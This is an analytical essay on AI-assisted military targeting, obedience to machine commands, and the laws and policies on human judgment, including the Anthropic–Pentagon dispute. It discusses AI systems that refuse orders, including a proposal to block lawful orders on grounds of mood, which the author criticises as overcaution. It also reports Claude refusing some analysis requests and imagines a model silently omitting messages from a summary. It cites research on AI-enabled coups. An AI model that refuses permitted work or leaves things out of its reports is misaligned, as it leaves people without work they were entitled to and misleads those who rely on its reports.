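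No one can punish a machine either, as Sparrow had argued about autonomous weapons. Soldiers under a machine's command would have a practical reason to object to this, since a human captain who wastes soldiers' lives may lose her job and has to write to the families. Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to hold a human further up the chain of command responsible. The families would then have someone to hold responsible, though that person may never have seen the plan.

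Some soldiers may still prefer whichever commander, human or software, brings more of them home, but they would struggle to find out which one that is. Suppose a company of 100 loses six people on a typical operation under human command and four under software. If soldiers compared one operation of each kind, chance alone would make the software's losses at least as high nearly a third of the time. Only headquarters, with records of many operations, could see the difference, and soldiers would have to trust it to report the figures honestly.

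### Obedience in the laboratory

If soldiers refused to take instructions from a machine, the rest would matter little. A few laboratory studies suggest that many people would comply.

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Cormier and colleagues (2013) at the University of Manitoba had volunteers rename computer files by hand, a pointless task designed to be very dull. When volunteers tried to stop, either a human experimenter or a small humanoid robot urged them to go on. The robot had less authority than the human, but 46 per cent of the volunteers in its group still kept working for the full 80 minutes, compared with 86 per cent in the human's group.

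For *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) staged a fire alarm and had a robot point people towards an unfamiliar exit when they could have left the way they had come in. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half of them had just watched it lose its way. *Obedience to Robot* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) came closer to military questions by putting a robot in charge of a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. About 90 per cent of participants pressed all ten switches that they believed would give another person electric shocks. The same group had earlier found about the same level of obedience to a human.

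None of these participants faced anything like combat. They were civilians who had agreed to take part in research, and they could reasonably assume that a scientist was overseeing the robot and had made sure nobody would get hurt. They may have been obeying the university rather than the robot. A soldier might likewise follow a tablet's instructions because the army issued it, and refusing has far more serious consequences in the military. But he may also be risking his life, and comrades beside him can say that the instruction is mad. In Milgram's experiments, participants defied the experimenter far more often when they saw others refuse first.

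### Whose order is it?

A program that assigns tasks has no military rank. Article 33 of the Rome Statute refers to orders from a government or a superior, and American military law punishes disobedience to officers and other members of the armed forces. Under current law, then, a soldier who ignores a task assigned by software commits an offence only if a person has ordered him to follow the software's instructions.

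Suppose a captain tells her platoon to carry out whatever tasks appear on the tablet until she returns, and the tablet assigns a corporal to occupy a farmhouse. If he stays where he is, prosecutors would say he disobeyed the captain. His lawyer could answer that she never mentioned a farmhouse. Under the American Manual for Courts-Martial, merely urging someone to do his military duty is not an order, and the lawyer could argue that the captain's instruction was nearly as vague. That argument would fail if the captain had reviewed and approved the farmhouse task.

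Suppose the corporal obeys, and the software directs him to fire on the farmhouse while a family is inside. He can say he relied on the captain's order, and the captain can say she didn't know what the task would be. Requiring an identified officer to approve each instruction involving force would make clear who is responsible, and the corporal would know whom to ask. It would also reduce the speed that made the software attractive.

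In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard ask whether a robot with advanced AI could give a human combatant an order. They are more interested in the reverse case, in which a human gives the order and the machine refuses.

### When nobody can refuse

People have sometimes prevented great harm by refusing orders. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, officers of the elite Alpha unit declined to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. But when Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing in May 1989, the army imprisoned him, and in June his former troops took part in the massacre under other officers.

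A ruler planning either crime needs enough people willing to take part. If a coup needs 20 crews and each has a one in ten chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 obey is about 12 per cent. If two technicians, each as likely to refuse as a crew, can launch obedient machines that do the same work, the chance is 81 per cent. Real crews don't decide independently, since one refusal encourages others and punishing one crew deters others from refusing, but needing fewer people still makes the crime easier. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes this a central point, warning that a leader with loyal military robots could do without human soldiers.

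People in a minotaur team can refuse to take part in an unlawful operation only if they recognise it as unlawful, so keeping them in the work may add less safety than it seems to. Software that divides an operation into small tasks could tell one soldier to close a road, another to deliver fuel and a third to load a drone. No single instruction would be manifestly unlawful, and none of the three would know that the road led to a village the drone was about to attack. Human staffs can divide work this way too, but the officers who draw up the plan have to know its purpose, and any of them may object.

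### Machines that decline

One response is to build the refusal into the machine. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that AI agents refuse to break certain basic laws even when the people they work for tell them to. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The constitution covers Anthropic's general models but not some specialised ones, so it doesn't settle how a military version would behave.

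Grimal and Pollard propose going beyond a ban on obvious crimes, with separate components that each check one aspect of an order, such as whether the target is what the commander thinks it is or whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate. They call these tests "robot rules of engagement". The law requires commanders to take all feasible precautions before an attack, and Grimal and Pollard argue that this may come to include letting an AI question a commander's decisions. They even consider an AI that refuses to launch nuclear weapons, which is roughly the check Major Hering found missing in 1973.

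They also want the machine to look for human failings, such as a desire for revenge, and to reject an order that shows them, even if it is lawful. This goes too far. An angry colonel may order a legal and urgent attack, and a program that blocks it because of his mood could leave a platoon without support.

Grimal and Pollard model helpful refusal on the anti-stall system that lowers an aircraft's nose when the pilot has raised it too far. Such systems prevent many accidents. But as the two writers acknowledge, a faulty one led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 MAX fleet, and a weapon that refuses orders could fail in the same way. Suppose an army gives 10,000 orders, ten of them unlawful. A machine that catches nine of the ten and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the lawful orders will block about 100 of them, so only about one refusal in 12 will be right.

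That may still be acceptable if refusing means stopping to ask. An independent officer could review 109 orders far more easily than 10,000, and most planned strikes can wait a few minutes, though a unit under missile attack can't. Sending the question up the chain of command also doesn't help when the person at the top is planning the massacre. The appeal would then have to go to someone the commander doesn't control, such as a court, and no court today could answer during an attack.

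An enemy who learned the machine's tests could also exploit them. They might paint red crosses on an ammunition store, or broadcast fake civilian phone signals like those in *Striking Blind*. People fall for such tricks too, but different crews may judge the same red cross differently, whereas a thousand drones running the same program would probably all refuse to attack or all be fooled into attacking.

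The hardest question is whose law the machine should apply. Grimal and Pollard note that American soldiers may disobey only a clearly unlawful order, while German soldiers may also disobey one that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose. The same drone might accept an order in one army and reject it in the other. Governments also interpret the law to suit themselves. Most of the experts Maurer cites consider the first strikes on the alleged drug boats illegal, but a machine loaded with the Trump administration's legal reasoning would presumably have accepted the orders for them.

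If the manufacturer set the software's rules, a private company would decide which of an elected government's orders the army carries out. A minister who wanted a coup could rewrite the rules beforehand if the defence ministry controlled them. A legislature could instead set the rules and require approval from outside the chain of command for any change. It would then need its own engineers to confirm that the software in the weapons was the version it had approved.

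## Rules that require human judgment

Most existing government rules on human judgment and military AI concern how engineers design weapons, how armies train the people who use software, and who is responsible for an attack. The main American, British and international rules don't entitle the crew who carry out an order to know the evidence behind it.

### Directive 3000.09

The best-known American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Lyngaas). Senior officials must also review most weapons that would select their own targets, before development and again before troops receive them.

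The directive doesn't define "appropriate". American diplomats told the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2018 that the right level of human judgment depends on the weapon and the situation, and that judgment need not mean manual control. A ship's captain facing a dozen missiles could exercise judgment by switching on an automatic defence and restricting it to fast objects heading for the ship. The same setting would be much harder to justify in a busy port. No fixed level would suit both cases, but the flexible wording makes it hard to prove that anyone has broken the rule.

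Software that only recommends targets largely falls outside the directive because it isn't a weapon. When Maven proposes a building, a person accepts it, and a crew launches a missile, the directive applies to the missile. The directive protects the crew's control over where the missile goes, but not their ability to find out what is there. The strike on the school in Minab may have complied with the directive, since the missiles seem to have hit what planners aimed them at.

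The Pentagon's broader AI principles of 2020 do cover decision-support systems. Under them, personnel should also use appropriate judgment, but how much is again unspecified. The law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions, but Lyngaas reports that it sets no explicit limits on where they can use AI in the kill chain.

At a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, said the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". The yearly budget for the group developing such weapons was set to rise from $225 million to $55 billion. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. His examples included an interceptor in space that might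 have to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of its launch.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered the rewrite on 5 June. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. By then it was working on a new Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for that work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new directive would close the biggest gap in the old one if it covered software for nominating targets, but not if it only made autonomous weapons quicker to approve.

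### Strategy, policy and training

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" military and treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect AI. He also ordered the department to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang reads this requirement as a sign that the Pentagon would reconsider its earlier restraints. The strategy may give commanders better tools, but it gives their subordinates no new way to check the orders they receive.

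British policy requires more understanding. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "relevant individuals" to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs. A 2024 directive on dependable AI turns the policy's principles into duties for the teams that build and use the systems. An analyst who vets targets is plainly a relevant individual, but a commander could reasonably read the policy as either including or excluding a gunner who receives the resulting coordinates.

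The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration is not legally binding. It covers decision-support systems, and states that endorse it agree to train personnel who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and guard against automation bias. A launcher crew that receives a coordinate neither uses the AI nor approves its use, so a state could keep this commitment without teaching the crew anything about the software that picked the target.

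The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, accepts that decision-support systems can help commanders gather information and may reduce harm to civilians. But it insists that these systems must support, rather than replace, the judgments the law requires people to make. For example, a program could estimate how many people are in a building, but a commander would still have to decide whether the expected deaths were excessive. This position addresses Lavender and Maven more directly than Directive 3000.09 does, but no army has to follow it.

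### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. Government experts instead have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

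UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted countries to reach a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

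About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to a Reuters report relayed in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, and in a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states backed a call for negotiations. In Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch cites the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions as precedents. But a treaty without the major military powers would not bind many of the armies most likely to use these weapons.

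News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. If a treaty limited each weapon to a small area, a short period and one type of military object, the operator could know much more before activating it. The treaty talks don't cover software that recommends targets to a person, so they would change little for a crew firing at coordinates from Maven.

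### The American defence bill

Congress may act sooner. Five senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026, according to Just Security, and the Senate Armed Services Committee included much of their content in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence policy bill. Senator Mark Kelly, whom the Pentagon had censured over the video on illegal orders, contributed a provision to keep humans in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

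The Senate draft would require AI systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Responsibility alone could leave an operator answerable for a decision she could not check. The more useful provisions would require systems to give controllers adequate monitoring data, allow people to intervene or stop the system, and keep records of the data and logic used to select targets. The Pentagon would also have to record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place. How much of this would apply to software like Maven depends on which systems the final text covers.

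The draft would also forbid the use of AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. This would keep a human in charge of the decision, but it would not provide the check on that person that Major Hering asked about.

Liang notes that the draft still urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The draft assigns the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed cutting by two-thirds. The House version mostly instructs the Pentagon to update its own directive and gives the department more discretion. ARI, an advocacy group, has called for that version to include stronger requirements for human oversight.

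Negotiators were still combining the two versions in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. If they drop the AI provisions, the next Congress could revive them. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Jack Reed, who helped write the Senate language, is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

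### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also restrict how a military uses its software. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but would not let the department use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The company argued that current models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that mass AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy.

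The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose. Its best argument is that a commander has to know beforehand that a program will do a lawful job. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the Pentagon, the court record describes Claude refusing some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic developed a version called Claude Gov to handle more national security work, but kept its two restrictions.

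In February 2026 Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. The law used for that designation defines a supply chain risk mainly as an adversary who might sabotage or subvert government systems.

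The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. That designation rests on a broader law, which covers anyone able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

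The Pentagon had already begun removing Claude, and the ruling supports its power to continue and to stop contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The court delayed the ruling's formal effect, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). As of late September, Anthropic had won under one law and lost under the other, and it said it was considering further review.

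A supplier's limits are another check that a soldier can't see. Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarise 50 intercepted messages about a house, and it leaves out four because they describe violence, including one that mentions children in the cellar. The analyst may notice the omission, but the crew ordered to bomb the house will not. A limit could also protect the people in the house, for example by stopping headquarters from letting software choose the target unaided. If the army then switched to a supplier without that limit, the order would look the same to the crew.

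Anthropic's two restrictions did not prevent the use of Claude in Maven during the Iran war, because people approved the targets. A soldier who read the contract would still have learned little about whether a particular target was right.

### "Humans make decisions"

Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." There is a good argument for adding no further rules. The law of war applies whatever tools an army uses. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for the lawful use of AI "rests with the human operator and the chain of command", and a commander who can't blame the software has a strong reason to check it. Detailed rules about software would also go out of date quickly, and a mandatory delay could get soldiers killed when they are under attack.

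Commanders without AI also make serious mistakes. Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009, recalls in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) that he authorised his men to fire because radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that he was responsible for the mistake. He thinks software that pointed out contradictions might have helped, but he still wants a person to make the decision.

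Critics answered Hegseth's argument on 16 September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives that can't pass laws. Witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). When an officer presses an approval button, the record of her agreement doesn't show whether she had time to think, evidence to examine or any real freedom to refuse.

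Hegseth can be right that people make the decisions even if critics are right that those decisions may involve little judgment. Comparing a program's error rate with the rate at which officers reject its recommendations would help settle how much control people have. If tests show that a program is wrong about one target in ten, and officers reject only one recommendation in a hundred, they are catching at most a tenth of its errors. The Pentagon could give Congress both rates in secret if publishing them would help an enemy.

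Gary Corn, the former military lawyer, said an investigation into Minab would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. That is a better test than whether a human approved the strike, because investigators would have to find out what the human knew. But investigators apply it after the attack, and a soldier needs something to check before firing.

### What a subordinate could check

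Five proposals would each give a crew something different, at a different cost in time.

| Proposal | What a subordinate could check | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Show the age and source of the data | Whether the evidence is recent and whether a person has seen the target | Seconds, plus a few minutes for each question it prompts |
| Log the use of AI | Little before firing; afterwards, what the software contributed | Almost none if logging is automatic |
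| Set a minimum review time | Whether the reviewer had the target for long enough | The full minimum for every target |
| Require independent legal review | Whether a lawyer outside the commander's control approved the strike | Minutes to hours |
| Protect the right to query | Whatever headquarters is able and willing to answer | Minutes for each question |

Showing the age of the data probably brings the most benefit for the effort. If a headquarters sends out 1,000 strike orders in a day and crews question one in 20, answering those 50 questions at five minutes each takes just over four hours of staff time. The date shown has to be that of the newest image or report. If it were the date of the last edit, a clerk who corrected a spelling mistake could make a seven-year-old description of a barracks look new.

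Logs would mainly help investigators, who couldn't establish whether AI had contributed to the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. They could also protect a soldier by showing what headquarters had told him. Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 already require its programmers to treat AI-written code as unverified and to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The Pentagon could treat targets suggested by AI in the same way.

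A minimum review time is the crudest of the five rules. Adding reviewers could keep up the number of strikes, but each strike would still be delayed. Judging by the figures for Lavender, extra minutes help little without new evidence, and a tired officer could open a file and wait for the time to pass. The rule would need exceptions for incoming missiles and moving targets, and a commander in a hurry might apply them too broadly. A requirement to open the newest image would be harder to satisfy without learning anything.

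Independent legal review would add a second person with a different job. According to War on the Rocks, British targeting uses a legal adviser to consider whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser to consider whether it would be wise. A crew could check that both had approved a target. But lawyers depend on the same target descriptions as everyone else, so a review is much more useful if the lawyer can demand a new picture and delay the strike until it arrives.

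The Pentagon has recently tried to speed up some reviews. In September Hegseth told officials to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days and to give a signed explanation for any request they reject, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. These reviews cover equipment, not individual strikes, and the hurry is understandable when drones are killing soldiers. Signed explanations could also encourage caution if an officer who approved a target had to sign one sentence explaining why the information was still current.

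A War on the Rocks article suggests using AI to challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. This could take seconds and might catch things that a tired reviewer misses. To catch a mistake like the one in Minab, the AI would need sources beyond the target database. The article concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

The person who fires would benefit most from a protected right to query. The text of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) on Bill Sponsor includes a section exempting retired members from military offences affecting political speech. That would help someone in Senator Kelly's position but not a serving pilot with an old photograph. A rule for her could allow one recorded question before a planned strike and forbid anyone to treat it as disobedience as long as she stayed ready to carry out the order.

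Commanders could fairly object that a frightened crew might use the question to stall while a target escapes, so the right to ask should probably cover only fixed targets. The rule should also require headquarters to give a date and the name of the officer who checked the evidence, because the pilot would learn nothing from a reply of "target confirmed".
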